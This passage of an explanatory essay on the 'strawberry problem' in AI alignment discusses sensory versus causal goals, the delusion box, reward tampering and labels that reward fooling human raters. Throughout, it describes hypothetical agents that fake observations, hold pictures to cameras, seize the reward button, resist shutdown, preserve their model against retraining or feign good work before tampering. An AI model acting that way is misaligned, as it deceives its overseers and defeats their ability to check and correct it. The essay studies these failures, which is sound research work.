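# The strawberry problem: how to specify a real object to an AI agent that could settle for an imitation

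## What the strawberry problem asks for

The strawberry problem is a thought experiment in AI alignment, the field that studies how to get AI systems to pursue the goals their designers intend. A designer wants an AI agent to give Sally a strawberry. The agent could buy or grow one, but it could also hand her a plastic one, so the designer needs a way to convey that plastic doesn't count. Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an alignment nonprofit, described the problem in 2016.

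The example is deliberately mundane. Nobody has to settle a moral question to know what a strawberry is, and a person sent to get one would almost never come back with a plastic one. An AI agent may lack whatever makes people so reliable at this. It could return any imitation, meaning anything that passes the available tests for a strawberry without being one, such as a photograph or a wax fruit.

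### World-models, utilities and labels

In this literature, an agent is a system that picks its actions for their results. *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* roughly describes such a system as one that searches over possible actions and chooses the one that does best on some measure of goodness. As the essay notes, this description is imperfect. A program that always picks actions beginning with the letter A would fit it, and many people pursue goals without having a fixed measure in their brains. The description is still good enough for the strawberry problem.

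To compare actions, the agent has to predict what each would lead to, using its world-model, the internal representation of its surroundings. A household robot's world-model might include the supermarket, the drawer of decorative plastic fruit, and Sally.

The measure of goodness is a separate part. Its standard form is a utility function, which assigns a number to every possible state of the world, with higher numbers for better states. The agent then scores an action by averaging over the states that might follow:

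expected utility of action a = the sum, over all states w, of P(w | a) × U(w)

Here P(w | a) is the probability, according to the world-model, that action a leads to state w, and U(w) is the utility of that state. Reward is a related idea from reinforcement learning, a training method that gives the system a number, the reward, after it acts and strengthens whatever behaviour brought high numbers. The designer controls the reward, but the trained system may not end up with a utility function that matches it.

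Suppose U is 1 when Sally holds a "strawberry" and 0 otherwise, and the designer's rule for "strawberry" is a red, heart-shaped object with small seeds on the outside. The plastic fruit in the drawer fits this rule. Suppose also that a trip to the supermarket, which sometimes sells out, succeeds with probability 0.9, while going to the drawer two metres away succeeds with probability 0.99. The agent opens the drawer. A flawless world-model or greater intelligence wouldn't change its choice, because U doesn't penalise plastic.

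This is why the goal needs separate attention from the agent's general competence. A commenter on *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), a post by Yudkowsky's MIRI colleague Nate Soares, divides an AI system into a world-model, a reward function and a plan, and asks where mistakes are likely to survive. The system can test its plan against its world-model in as many scenarios as its computing power allows. Reality can expose a false world-model, though the commenter expects some trouble there too, since a model may be wrong in only a few special places and still do great damage. Neither check covers the reward function. The designer's true preferences are complicated, and the data that convey them may contain systematic errors. A robot that wrongly believes the supermarket is open will discover its mistake at the locked door, but a robot that counts plastic fruit as strawberries will find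 what it expected and see no sign of an error.

Writing the right rule into U by hand looks hopeless for anything as irregular as a fruit, and the obvious alternative is to teach the rule by example. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Identifying causal goal concepts from sensory data*, imagines a teacher who shows objects to an AI's webcam and sorts them into strawberries and non-strawberries. Each time, the system receives the webcam's pixels as a training example and the teacher's verdict as its label. Training adjusts the system until its classifications match the labels, and the designer hopes that it will sort new objects the same way. But because the system receives only pixels, a printed picture in front of the webcam might satisfy the learned rule as well as a real strawberry does, and so might an object good enough to fool the teacher.

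### Yudkowsky's statement and its limits

The strawberry problem is formally called goal-concept identification. In an entry of that name in the online encyclopedia Arbital, Yudkowsky (2016) asks how to communicate a simple goal to an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to learn and act across many domains as humans do. His sample goal is "give me a strawberry, and not a fake plastic strawberry either".

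The designer has to convey a concept that separates edible strawberries from plastic ones and nontoxic strawberries from poisonous ones. A botanist would still call a poisoned strawberry a strawberry, but it is no good for Sally. The concept is therefore somewhat narrower than the dictionary word, and it depends on the purpose of the errand.

Yudkowsky defines a goal concept in a comment on the entry. A concept sorts states of the world, or of part of it, into positive and negative instances, either sharply or by degree. A goal concept marks out the set of worlds that a satisficing agent, one that settles for any good enough outcome, tries to steer into. In symbols, a sharp goal concept is a function C from states of the world to {0, 1}, while a utility function U maps states to real numbers and can also rank the acceptable states against each other. The U in the supermarket example took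 only the values 0 and 1, so it was a bad goal concept written as a utility function.

Much of the entry consists of things that Yudkowsky sets aside at this level:

- Harmful methods. An agent that mugs a passer-by for a punnet of strawberries has still identified the right object.
- Side effects, however far down the chain of consequences they turn up.
- The whole of human values. The agent needs one small concept and no general account of what people care about.
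- Philosophical doubt about what "strawberry" ought to mean. Yudkowsky supposes that some things are definitely strawberries and that people are happy with their sense of which ones, so long as nobody is deliberately trying to fool it.

That last proviso is important because an agent searching for whatever object passes with the least effort might do exactly what the proviso rules out. Yudkowsky thinks the other exclusions matter too, but he expects a designer to combine the strawberry concept with other safeguards, such as conservatism (staying close to familiar cases), low impact (changing little else in the world) and mild optimization (not pushing the goal to its extreme).

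Narrowing the problem this way makes failures easier to diagnose. If a designer asks for human flourishing and gets something dreadful, observers could argue for years about whether the designer had a poor idea of flourishing or the agent never acquired the idea at all. With a strawberry, everyone agrees on what the agent should have delivered. *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* gives the same reason for studying an AI that makes diamonds, since that target avoids the complexity of human value and still tests whether anyone can align the system.

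How much the strawberry problem matters depends on which part of alignment is hardest. Soares thinks that working out how to aim an AGI at anything is harder than working out where to aim it. If he is right, the strawberry problem contains most of the difficulty of alignment without most of the distractions. Someone who expects the main trouble to come from disagreements over values will see it as a much smaller part of alignment.

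### Can the problem be stated without a design?

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, doubted that Yudkowsky had isolated a problem yet. In the comments on Arbital's *Goal-concept identification*, he wrote that people would struggle to think clearly about such problems, or even to tell which of them are real, until someone said more specifically what a goal is, what a concept is, and what the overall system looks like, even very roughly. He accepted that it can help to pose concrete problems before anyone has a clear model of powerful AI, but he suspected that one needs at least some model in which the questions make sense.

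Yudkowsky replied that the questions have "obvious unbounded formulations", meaning that one can pose them for an idealised agent with unlimited computing power, like the one in the formula above. U is an explicit part of that agent, so it is clear what it means to ask which U the designer should choose. He conceded that a separable goal is "more ephemeral" in the neural networks that researchers were then training by reinforcement. His definition of a goal concept came later in the same reply.

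Christiano then asked how communicating a goal concept differs from communicating a goal. Communicating a goal means communicating a goal concept to an agent that will then optimise for it. He also asked whether the whole problem was just value learning (the project of having an AI learn what people want) for values that are simple, local and philosophically unproblematic. Yudkowsky broadly agreed with that description, but he was looking for separate terms because the field used "value" both for any goal whatever and for what humans ought to want. His provisional term was "outcome-preference-criterion learning".

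The reply seems to answer about half of Christiano's complaint. The formula shows that the question is coherent, and that an agent can have excellent beliefs and a bad goal concept at the same time. It doesn't show how to pose the question for a trained network, where the designer never fills in a U and has only examples, rewards and instructions to work with. Such a network could learn a concept without pursuing it. The idealised agent doesn't help us tell learning a concept from pursuing it, because by definition it pursues whatever is in its U.

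### The strawberry duplication task

"The strawberry problem" is also the name of a later and much harder challenge, which Yudkowsky described to the writer and podcaster Sam Harris in a conversation that MIRI published as *Sam Harris and Eliezer Yudkowsky on “AI: Racing Toward the Brink”* (2018). The AI must make two strawberries that are identical down to the cellular level, though not the molecular level, and put them on a plate without wrecking the world. Neither problem is related to the puzzle about how many Rs the word "strawberry" contains, which Language Log's *AIs on Rs in "strawberry"* (2024) discusses.

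He chose it because it is hard enough to force the AI to invent new biotechnology, is clearly physically possible, and doesn't sound like a deep moral question. He estimated that solving it would be 90% of the work of alignment, "if not 99%". The danger he had in mind was what an AI might do to get the strawberries onto the plate, not that it might use plastic ones. It might find it convenient to build further superintelligences, stop anyone from shutting it down, or put up giant fortresses around the fruit to push the probability of success as close to 1 as possible.

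Soares assigns a job to each part of the task. Copying at the level of cells requires the AI to be capable. If it duplicates a strawberry and doesn't do something else instead, its makers have shown that they can direct it. If it then does nothing further, that indicates that the AI is corrigible, meaning roughly that it lets its operators correct it or switch it off. (Soares allows one other explanation, that the AI is very well aligned to a delicate human notion of inaction.)

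Of the three, direction overlaps with Sally's strawberry, and Soares thinks early success there proves little. He imagines a team that trains AI systems in video games and simulations and finds that they readily pursue objectives described in English. The systems then become capable far outside the situations they were trained in, but the direction fails to carry over. He thinks this would happen because many different tasks teach the same lessons about accurate and useful thinking, so competence tends to converge, while nothing comparable pulls the system's objective towards the one its designer chose. He presents this as a prediction and says he is summarising his position more than arguing for it.

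Several readers of the post disliked the task itself. One commenter considered it far harder than getting an AI to make lots of dogs, and doubted that it has a solution no harder than the alignment humanity actually needs. On this view even a well-aligned AI would fail, because an AI that cared about people would not copy a fruit and then do nothing while 1.8 people die every second. The commenter also found "do nothing else" an unnatural thing to want. Training probably produces habits of thought that switch on in certain situations. If those habits led an AI to breed one puppy, they would presumably lead it to breed another, and it would notice that it had to keep running to do so.

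Another commenter complained that the task matches nothing people care about, that "identical on the cellular level" lacks scientific grounding, and that "nothing else" has no clear boundary, since the atoms for the strawberry have to come from somewhere. Someone replied that the humans could stock a room with materials, or a football stadium if necessary, and require the AI to do the job without steering the large-scale state of the world outside. They also argued that the task is relevant because it resembles, in kind and in difficulty, what some alignment researchers call a pivotal act, a single large feat that would keep anyone else from building a catastrophic AI.

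The boundary reply seems adequate. The puppy argument is harder to answer, but it concerns stopping, which Sally's errand doesn't require. An agent that brought her far too many real strawberries would fail the duplication task but still have identified the concept Yudkowsky asked for in 2016.

The second commenter proposed a simpler test, in which a robot enters an unfamiliar home and makes coffee with whatever it finds there. The reply was that such a robot can be far less intelligent, and that people can easily understand, oversee and check what it does. Much the same is true of Sally's errand when the agent has only ordinary abilities, since she can bite into the fruit to find out whether it is real. The errand becomes hard to specify to the extent that the agent can make imitations that pass the checks people actually make.

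## Goals about sensations and goals about objects

An agent can pass a check by making a better imitation or by interfering with whatever people use to check. A simple way to interfere is to hold a printed picture in front of the designer's webcam. Whether the agent has any reason to do this depends on what its utility function takes as input.

A sensory goal is a utility function over observations. It assigns a number U_S(o) to each possible sensor report o, such as an array of webcam pixels. A causal goal is a utility function over the things in the world that cause those reports. It assigns a number U_C(w) to each state of the world w, as the agent's world-model describes that state. (The agent has no way to score the world except through its model, which will matter later.) A causal goal uses the expected-utility formula given earlier, with U_C in place of U. For a sensory goal, the sum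 runs over observations instead:

expected sensory utility of action a = the sum, over all observations o, of P(o | a) × U_S(o)

Both agents use a world-model. The agent with the sensory goal needs it to predict which actions will produce the right pixels, and it may model strawberries very accurately without ever having one as its goal. According to Yudkowsky, a teacher at the webcam is really trying to convey that a "proximal cause" of the pixels is a strawberry.

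Suppose that fetching a strawberry succeeds with probability 0.9, that a fetched strawberry always shows up on the webcam, and that a failed trip leaves the plate empty. Holding a picture of a strawberry up to the webcam produces strawberry pixels with probability 0.999 but never produces a real strawberry. Each utility function is 1 if its goal is met and 0 otherwise.

| Action | Expected sensory utility | Expected causal utility |
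|---|---|---|
| Fetch a strawberry | 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9 | 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9 |
| Hold up a picture | 0.999 × 1 + 0.001 × 0 = 0.999 | 1 × 0 = 0 |

The agent with the sensory goal holds up the picture, and the agent with the causal goal buys a strawberry. The second agent wouldn't use the picture even if it fooled the webcam more reliably. But if the agents could fool the webcam only half the time, both would fetch the fruit, and an observer couldn't tell which goal either of them had. So good behaviour from a system that is bad at faking is weak evidence about its goal.

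Ordinary training seems to push agents towards goals about sensations. Arbital's *Environmental goals* explains that machine learning typically optimises an agent's behaviour around what it senses, while the designer wants a result in the environment, such as an apricot on a plate. The agent gets only a video feed and a reward signal from a person with a button. MIRI's 2016 talk *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* describes a robot that earns reward when a human rates its sandwiches highly. If the robot becomes capable enough, it can earn the most reward by taking the button from the human and pressing it itself.

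### The delusion box

A picture can imitate a strawberry for one camera at one angle, but Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, considered an agent that can rewrite everything its sensors deliver. They split the environment into an inner environment, where the strawberries would be, and a "delusion box" between it and the agent. Each action combines an ordinary action for the inner environment with a program d for the box. The inner environment returns an observation, and the agent receives the output of d applied to that observation. At first d passes everything through unchanged.

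Ring and Orseau asked which of four agents would use the box. They modelled all four on AIXI, an idealised agent too demanding for any real computer to run, and gave each a different utility function:

- The reinforcement-learning agent's utility is the reward in its latest observation, between 0 and 1. It programs the box to show a reward of 1 for ever.
- The goal-seeking agent gets a utility of 1, once, when its observations satisfy some condition, and each step of delay halves the value. It uses the box when that satisfies the condition sooner.
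- The prediction-seeking agent gets a utility of 1 for every observation it predicts correctly. It has the box output something easy to predict.
- The knowledge-seeking agent wants observations that rule out as many possible environments as it can. It doesn't use the box consistently, because its own program can't teach it anything about the inner environment.

For the first two, Ring and Orseau also work out how confident the agent must be that the box exists. Let p be that probability and r the average reward for honest work. Using the box is worth at least p, even if it earns nothing when the box turns out not to exist. Honest work is worth at most p × r + (1 − p), even if it earns full reward whenever there is no box. Using the box is therefore sure to be worth more once p > 1/(2 − r). With r = 0.9, the agent will use the box by the time it is about 91% sure the box exists.

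Only the goal-seeking agent has a sensory goal in the sense used here, and it may need much less confidence that the box will work before choosing it. Suppose fetching a strawberry takes five steps and the box can display the required pixels in two. The threshold is then a probability of 2^(2−5), or one in eight.

These arguments are informal, and they assume that the agent has already explored enough to learn about the box. The conclusion about sensory goals is still hard to avoid, because a device that can produce any observation can produce the ones that count as success. The reinforcement-learning agent could fake only its reward and still see the rest of the world, whereas the goal-seeking agent has to replace its observations and so can no longer see the world. The knowledge-seeking agent keeps observing the real world but has no particular reason to bring Sally anything.

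### Scoring outcomes with the present world-model

Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proposed computing utility in two steps. The agent infers a model of the environment from its history of observations and actions, then scores the hidden states of that model. If h is the history, q the model and z a possible history of hidden states, then:

u(h) = the sum, over all z, of P(z | h, q) × u_q(h, z)

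Hibbard took the idea from his own motives. He cares whether his dogs are happy, and when they are out of sight he judges this from his mental picture of them resting in the kitchen. A film about happy dogs wouldn't change his judgment, because he knows it's a film.

Such an agent has no incentive to hold up the picture, for the same reason. Its current model predicts that doing so would produce strawberry pixels but no strawberry, and only the prediction about the strawberry itself affects the score.

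Could the agent still profit by making its later self believe in the strawberry? Not if the later self remembers what it did and reasons with the same model. By the rules of probability:

P(strawberry | a) = the sum, over all o, of P(o | a) × P(strawberry | a, o)

If a is the action of holding up the picture, the left side is 0. Every term on the right must then be 0, so no observation the agent considers possible could convince it afterwards that there is a strawberry. The history has to include actions because an agent that remembered only its observations might mistake its own picture for a real strawberry.

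A loophole remains if the agent can alter the model it reasons with. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) examines this loophole among other ways agents can interfere with their rewards. The paper uses a grid world to illustrate tampering with the inputs of a reward function. An agent should bring diamonds to a goal area, and its reward depends on how many diamonds it sees there. It sees four tiles at a time, and by stepping on a special tile it can add a fake diamond to its view, like a small picture taped to a camera lens. The agent gets the highest observed reward by covering all four visible tiles with fakes and then walking to the goal area.

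Everitt and colleagues analyse a repair, which they credit to Hibbard, that gives the reward function the agent's beliefs about the diamonds instead of its raw observations. But the way those beliefs are encoded can change. One model might represent 90% confidence in the first of two states as (0.9, 0.1), and another might represent the same belief as (0.1, 0.9). If the encoding changes and the reward function stays the same, it will reward the wrong thing. They therefore have the agent evaluate future situations with its current model.

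The agent could be designed in two ways. If it takes account of how its successors will act under a changed model, it may have a reason to preserve the current model, which could put it at odds with designers who want to improve the model by further training. If it instead plans as if its current model would choose all its later actions, it has no reason to influence the model, provided that the reward function is fixed and the model affects the world only through the agent's actions. The second design looks preferable for delivering strawberries, even though its assumption about later actions is false.

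A model-based agent also has reason to avoid the delusion box because it would lose information there. Hibbard shows this in a small made-up world with three hidden on-off variables. Two sensors report two of them, and the agent scores 1 whenever its action matches the third. The variables follow a fixed pattern, except that at each step there is a 1% chance that one of them takes the opposite value. The agent can overwrite both sensors, but it would then lose track of the pattern. Without knowledge of the third variable, it would score only 0.5 on average, so it leaves the sensors alone.

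This second reason is weaker than the first. Hibbard notes that in a fully deterministic world, an agent with an accurate model would no longer need further observations, and its utility function would put no extra value on them. Such an agent might therefore lose nothing by deceiving itself, though it would also gain nothing.

### What scoring by the model leaves open

Making a goal causal rules out the picture but not necessarily the plastic fruit. The rule that sent the agent to the drawer was already causal, because it was about objects in the world, but it was still wrong. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) reserves the term "wireheading" for interference with the measurement itself. By that definition, holding up a picture is wireheading, while delivering plastic fruit to a designer whose rule accepts it exploits a bad rule without interfering with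 the measurement. Everitt and colleagues likewise say that their designs leave open how to specify a good reward function.

The strawberry also has to be in the agent's model. According to Hibbard, a designer who knows the environment completely, as in chess, can write the goal directly in terms of a ready-made model, while one who knows nothing about it can't define a model-based utility function. The physical world falls between these cases. There the designer has to supply a specification, perhaps a text description or some images, and hope that it matches something in the model the agent learns. Hibbard's own example specifies "the environment variable that is not observed", which works only because there is exactly one such variable. He assumes that some algorithm, which he doesn't describe, will do the matching in realistic cases.

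That assumption contains much of the strawberry problem. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2014) also expects future systems to learn models more complex than people's, which would make the matching harder to check.

Even an agent whose goal is attached to the right object can fail because its model of the world is wrong. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* (2013), Hibbard accepts that his agents need accurate models, but replies that inaccurate ones cause much simpler failures than self-deception. He gives the example that he might shoot himself while drying his hair if he mistook a pistol for a hair dryer. His reply seems fair for factual errors. An agent that wants a real strawberry has a reason to look more closely if it suspects that the one in the bowl is wax, while an agent that wants strawberry pixels does not. But closer inspection won't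 help an agent whose goal is attached to the wrong thing, such as the fruit's appearance or the labeller's approval.

How might the goal get attached to the right thing? Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016), in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, sketch a method for a robot that should put a sandwich in a room. A person places a real sandwich there while the system watches, and the system records the state it believes the world to be in. Call that state G. The system then learns a function φ that compresses each complicated state into a short list of numbers, and it scores a state S by how close it comes to G:

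U(S) = −‖φ(S) − φ(G)‖²

Whether the robot prefers a real sandwich to an imitation depends on φ. Taylor and colleagues compare state A, where a real sandwich is in the room, with state B, where a printed picture is in front of the camera, a rock of the right weight is on the scale, and a person has been tricked into pressing the reward button. The two states give the same readings now but different ones later, since moving the camera in state B would reveal the paper. If the system chooses φ to help predict future observations, φ(A) and φ(B) should differ, and the robot would prefer the real sandwich.

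In state C, the robot has unplugged its sensors and connected them to a virtual reality in which every future observation matches what would follow from A. Predicting future observations can't distinguish C from A, so φ may treat them as equal. Taylor and colleagues suggest looking at the past too. Just before entering the virtual reality, the robot was in a state where it could still have found out that there was no sandwich. If φ can change only slowly, it can't jump from its value in that state to a value close to A's.

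Suppose, for example, that the earlier state lies 10 units from A and φ can move at most 2 units per step. After one step, the robot is still at least 8 units away. But five steps of 2 units would cover the distance, so the limit on its own does not stop a robot from entering its virtual reality gradually. Taylor and colleagues present the idea as worth exploring and say it still needs formalising and testing.

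*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) keeps the reward signal but has the agent treat it as evidence about an unknown true utility function over states. Each state also has a self-delusion function that turns the true reward reading into the one the agent sees. If a tampered sensor reports 1 whatever happens, for example, its reading is no evidence about the true utility. According to Taylor and colleagues, this eases the problem of relating observations to utilities, but the designer still needs a way to represent the world's state and a reasonable prior over possible utility functions. For Sally's errand, the prior has to give enough weight to a utility function that values a real strawberry.

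### Would better sensors be enough?

Perhaps all this is unnecessary and the webcam is just a poor sensor. Animals can't perceive nourishment directly either, so they rely on tongues and noses that respond to particular molecules. A photograph of a strawberry can fool the eye, but nobody who licks it will mistake it for food. People have become very good at imitating sights and sounds, but much less of what they eat is imitation. A robot that could taste would reject the printed picture and most plastic fruit.

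Artificial sweeteners are a hard case for this view. Saccharin, discovered in 1879, tastes hundreds of times sweeter than sugar but supplies practically no energy. Faking an entire strawberry is much harder than faking sweetness, but an agent only has to fake what the sensor responds to. A defender of the view could add digestion as a check, since a body can't live on saccharin, but digestion would destroy the strawberry, and Sally wants it whole.

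Adding sensors helps until the agent gets better at fooling them. Suppose an agent can fool each sensor with probability 0.97, independently of the others. It fools three at once with probability 0.97³, or about 0.913, which is still higher than the 0.9 probability of succeeding by fetching the fruit. With four sensors the figure falls to about 0.885, so even an agent with a sensory goal fetches the fruit. If its skill then rises to 0.98 per sensor, it fools all four with probability 0.922 and goes back to faking. The delusion box makes matters worse because it removes the independence: an agent that controls the cable from the sensors doesn't need to fool them one by one.

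For this reason, Taylor and colleagues doubt that increasingly elaborate sensors will work for highly capable systems. They would prefer a goal under which an agent gains nothing by fooling every sensor at once. An agent with that goal would still value good sensors, because they would help it check whether its strawberry was real.

### A test for causal goals

In 2016 Yudkowsky described a small version of the problem that researchers could try to solve. They would have to exhibit an algorithm that:

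- (a) has a causal model of its environment;
- (b) can learn concepts at any level of that model, including the level of sense data;
- (c) can learn a goal concept and pursue it;
- (d) could spoof its own senses or make fake versions of objects;
- (e) learns the causal goal and pursues only that, although spoofing is open to it.

Part (b) stops a designer from succeeding by removing the sensory concepts, which would leave the agent with no wrong goal to learn. An agent that succeeded this way would provide little evidence about systems that can learn both kinds of goal.

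No published experiment up to 2026 appears to meet all five parts. Hibbard's agent with the three hidden variables comes close in theory. It learns a causal model, and it could overwrite its sensors but doesn't. However, the designer writes its goal in advance, so it doesn't learn a goal concept from examples. Hibbard also only argues that the agent would behave this way, and doesn't train one. The diamond world of Everitt and colleagues has similar gaps. They conclude that a suitable belief-based reward function exists, but leave open how easy it would be to design or train one.

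Experiments with running agents mostly show the opposite of (e). *AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration, includes a grid world with a tile that lets the agent modify its own sensors so that it reads every reward as roughly 10^16. This environment provides (d), and its designers built it to illustrate that wireheading is the rational choice for a reward-maximiser.

*Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) reports trials of agents with bounded, "homeostatic" rewards, which resemble an appetite that can be satisfied. On a task called DoorKey, the agents succeeded in 71 of 80 runs when they had no way to tamper, and in 2 of 80 when they did. On a second task, they succeeded in all 20 runs without the tamper action and in none with it, where the experimenters had expected 6 successes. The experiments therefore provide a version of (d) and fail (e) by a wide margin. They don't refute the model-based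 repair, since an agent can still obtain a satiable reward by tampering.

For a trained network, even (a) can be hard to establish. *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes a theorem for recovering an agent's world-model from its choices across many altered versions of an environment, such as versions with one variable held constant or some observations hidden. The technique assumes that the agent's utility is known, but in the strawberry problem the designer is trying to find out the utility.

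Part (e) is harder to demonstrate if the agent is sophisticated enough. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that an agent planning to tamper with its reward might do its assigned work in the meantime to avoid suspicion. Such an agent could deliver real strawberries throughout the test and still have a sensory goal. A convincing demonstration would therefore need to offer the agent a spoof that works and that it has no reason to think anyone would notice.

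## What labelled examples point to

A causal goal has to be about a particular cause, and a webcam image has many, including the fruit, the farm that grew it and the person who put it on the plate. Labels are supposed to show the agent which cause the designer means, but the labels also have causes. In *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger*, Yudkowsky (2016) worries that an agent could learn about what causes the labels instead of about strawberries.

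In his example, the designer wants a strawberry on a pedestal in front of the agent's webcam. One person, the presenter, chooses objects and puts them on the pedestal. A second person, the labeller, watches and presses a button to mark a positive example whenever she sees what looks like a strawberry. After training, the agent supplies its own objects.

The agent could then make a plastic strawberry realistic enough that the labeller presses the button, or build a small robot that runs over and presses it. The designer wanted neither outcome, but anyone who judges success by whether the button was pressed would count both. A third person with an override button would only give the agent one more person to fool or bypass.

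### From the farm to the button

A farm grows the strawberry, the presenter carries it to the pedestal, and the labeller sees it, judges it and presses the button. Each link suggests a concept that fits ordinary training examples about as well as "strawberry" does:

| Link | Concept | What else would satisfy it |
|---|---|---|
| Farm | Comes from a strawberry farm | A leaf from the same field |
| Presenter | Something the presenter brings in as a strawberry | A wax fruit that fooled the presenter |
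| Pedestal | A strawberry is on the pedestal | Nothing; this is the intended concept |
| Labeller's view | Looks like a strawberry from where she stands | A good picture |
| Labeller's judgement | Makes her think it is a strawberry | A convincing plastic fruit, or a change to her brain |
| Button | Makes the button go down | The robot with legs |

Yudkowsky names the concepts for the farm, the judgement and the button, and the others follow the same pattern. The farm concept can also be too narrow, since it leaves out a strawberry from someone's garden. The presenter could rule out the farm concept fairly easily by bringing in a garden strawberry and some leaves from the farm. The concepts further down the chain are harder to rule out, because every example reaches the agent through the labeller and her button.

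### Why accuracy favours the button

Yudkowsky's argument has roughly these premises:

1. The labels come from the far end of a causal chain, several links after the strawberry.
2. The people in the chain make mistakes, and some of the mistakes follow a pattern.
3. A concept about a later link can predict these mistakes as well as the correct labels, while a concept about strawberries predicts only the correct labels.
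4. Training selects the concept that predicts the labels best.
5. The agent eventually understands people well enough to represent the later links.

Training will therefore lead the agent to prefer a concept like "whatever gets the button pressed". If the agent also pursues that concept, it has a reason to make plastic fruit or try to take control of the button.

Later links match the label more often, as a made-up example shows. Suppose the labeller judges 98% of objects correctly, and her button press matches her judgement 99% of the time. "There is a strawberry on the pedestal" then agrees with the label in about 97% of cases, "she thinks it is a strawberry" in 99%, and "the button went down" in all of them. The general version of this is the data-processing inequality from information theory. If each link in a chain depends only on the link before it, an earlier link can never carry more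 information about the end of the chain than a later one.

A learner that adopts a later concept, such as the button press, still has to know a good deal about strawberries, because real strawberries usually make the labeller press the button. But knowing about strawberries isn't enough to predict every press. In Yudkowsky's example, the labeller slips on a banana peel and accidentally marks a scarf as a strawberry. Facts about strawberries, farms or the labeller's opinion of scarves don't explain that label, so to fit it, a learner has to take account of banana peels on the control-room floor.

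Yudkowsky returned to the argument in *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect that powerful AI will kill everyone. That version emphasises "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors" by human raters. The explanation that best predicts people's answers must also predict these errors, so it gives high scores to the cases that mislead people. This is a better argument than the banana peel example, because a learner can generalise very little from a single accident.

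The failure may also appear only after testing. An agent that understands strawberries but not people doesn't have the labeller concept, so it learns the intended concept and passes its tests. If it later comes to understand the labeller, the labeller concept starts to fit the examples better. Yudkowsky says this may count as a "context disaster", his term for a system that works well during development and fails in later use because the conditions are different.

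### Counting the cost in bits

How much data would it take for the labeller concept to win? One way to answer is to assume that the learner prefers whichever concept gives the shortest total description of the labels. The total has two parts:

total description length = bits to state the concept + bits to list the labels it gets wrong

The following figures are purely illustrative. Take 1,000 labels, of which 10 are wrong. There are about 2.6 × 10^23 ways to choose 10 items out of 1,000, and the base-2 logarithm of that number is about 78, so listing the errors costs about 78 bits. With 100,000 labels and the same error rate, there are 1,000 errors, and listing them costs about 8,000 bits. (Both figures leave out the few bits needed to say how many errors there are.)

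Let S be the number of bits needed to state the strawberry concept. Suppose a model of the labeller takes S + 2,000 bits to state and predicts all her errors.

| | 1,000 labels | 100,000 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Strawberry concept and a list of errors | S + 78 | S + 8,000 |
| Model of the labeller | S + 2,000 | S + 2,000 |

The small dataset strongly favours the strawberry concept over a model of the labeller, but the large one strongly favours the model. The two break even at about 25,000 labels. In general, the model of the labeller is favoured once it takes less information to specify than the errors it explains. Collecting more labels of the same quality therefore makes the problem worse, because it adds more of those errors.

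A learner needs the 2,000 bits if it starts without a model of the labeller. A capable agent will probably have one already, because predicting people is useful for many other tasks. It then needs only enough bits to specify which part of its world-model the labels depend on. If 50 bits are enough, the agent will favour the labeller concept even with 1,000 labels. This is one way the late failure can happen without any change in the data.

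The same calculation counts against the banana peel example. Recording which one of 1,000 labels is wrong takes about 10 bits, and encoding a theory of slippery floors surely takes more. A learner with any preference for simplicity would therefore treat the scarf as an exception.

### When the strawberry concept wins

Errors that follow no pattern don't favour the labeller concept, since no model of the labeller can predict them. Real errors are probably a mixture of patterned and random ones. If the model predicts only a tenth of the 1,000 errors in the large dataset, it saves about 670 bits, which is less than the 2,000 bits it adds. If it predicts half of them, it saves about 3,500 bits, which is enough to favour the labeller concept. The argument therefore requires only that people's mistakes be predictable enough for the amount of data.

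Better labelling also helps, and the labeller could improve hers by inspecting the fruit more closely or biting into a sample. If she made 100 errors instead of 1,000 in 100,000 labels, listing them would take only about 1,140 bits, and the strawberry concept would again give the shortest description of the labels. Which errors remain also matters. A designer might add plastic strawberries to the training set to teach the agent that plastic doesn't count. This works for the ones the labeller recognises, but any that fool her teach the agent to count convincing plastic as strawberries. Even perfect labels would only remove the advantage of the later concepts, because "whatever she judges to be a strawberry" would still fit every example.

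A designer can also strengthen the learner's preference for simplicity. If each bit of the concept counts as much as five bits of listed errors, the model of the labeller counts as 10,000 bits, more than the 8,000 it saves. But this only raises the break-even point to about 124,000 labels, and too strong a preference for simplicity could make the learner pick the concept "red thing" instead of "strawberry".

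The designer could also fix the goal concept before the agent learns about people, so that later learning can't replace it with a better predictor of the button. But then the agent can't use later labels to correct mistakes, such as a belief that white strawberries aren't strawberries. The agent may also lack the evidence it needs to predict the button better. A webcam that shows only the pedestal gives no information about the control-room floor, so the agent would have to learn about the banana peel some other way. This seems like weak protection against an agent that knows a lot about people in general, since it could work out from the pixels alone which wax fruit would fool a human.

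Training an agent on labels, like training it on rewards, may not give it the matching goal. *AGI Ruin* gives the example of natural selection, which optimised humans for passing on their genes, yet humans use contraception. Likewise, an agent trained on the labels might not end up wanting button presses, but there is little reason to expect it to want strawberries either. The essay concedes that human motives point partly at things in the outside world, but says this happened by accident and claims that no known training method can do it on purpose.

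The argument is therefore much stronger as a warning about the labels than as a prediction about any particular system. It gives a reason to expect trouble from a learner that fits large amounts of flawed data very closely, understands people, and keeps revising its goal to fit the data. For a learner without those features, the labels may well favour a real strawberry over an imitation.

### Evaluators who see only part of the scene

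A related result holds even if the labeller makes no mistakes and the agent doesn't represent her. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) study reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which companies use to train chatbots. People choose the behaviour they prefer from each pair they are shown. A reward model learns to predict their choices, and the AI system trains to get high scores from it. Lang and colleagues assume that people see only part of what matters and fill in the rest from their beliefs, whereas earlier theorists assumed that people see all of it.

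Let s be everything that happens in one run of the task, O(s) what the human observes, and G(s) how good the run really is. B(s′ | O(s)) is the probability that the human gives to some possible run s′ after seeing O(s). The run then looks this good to her:

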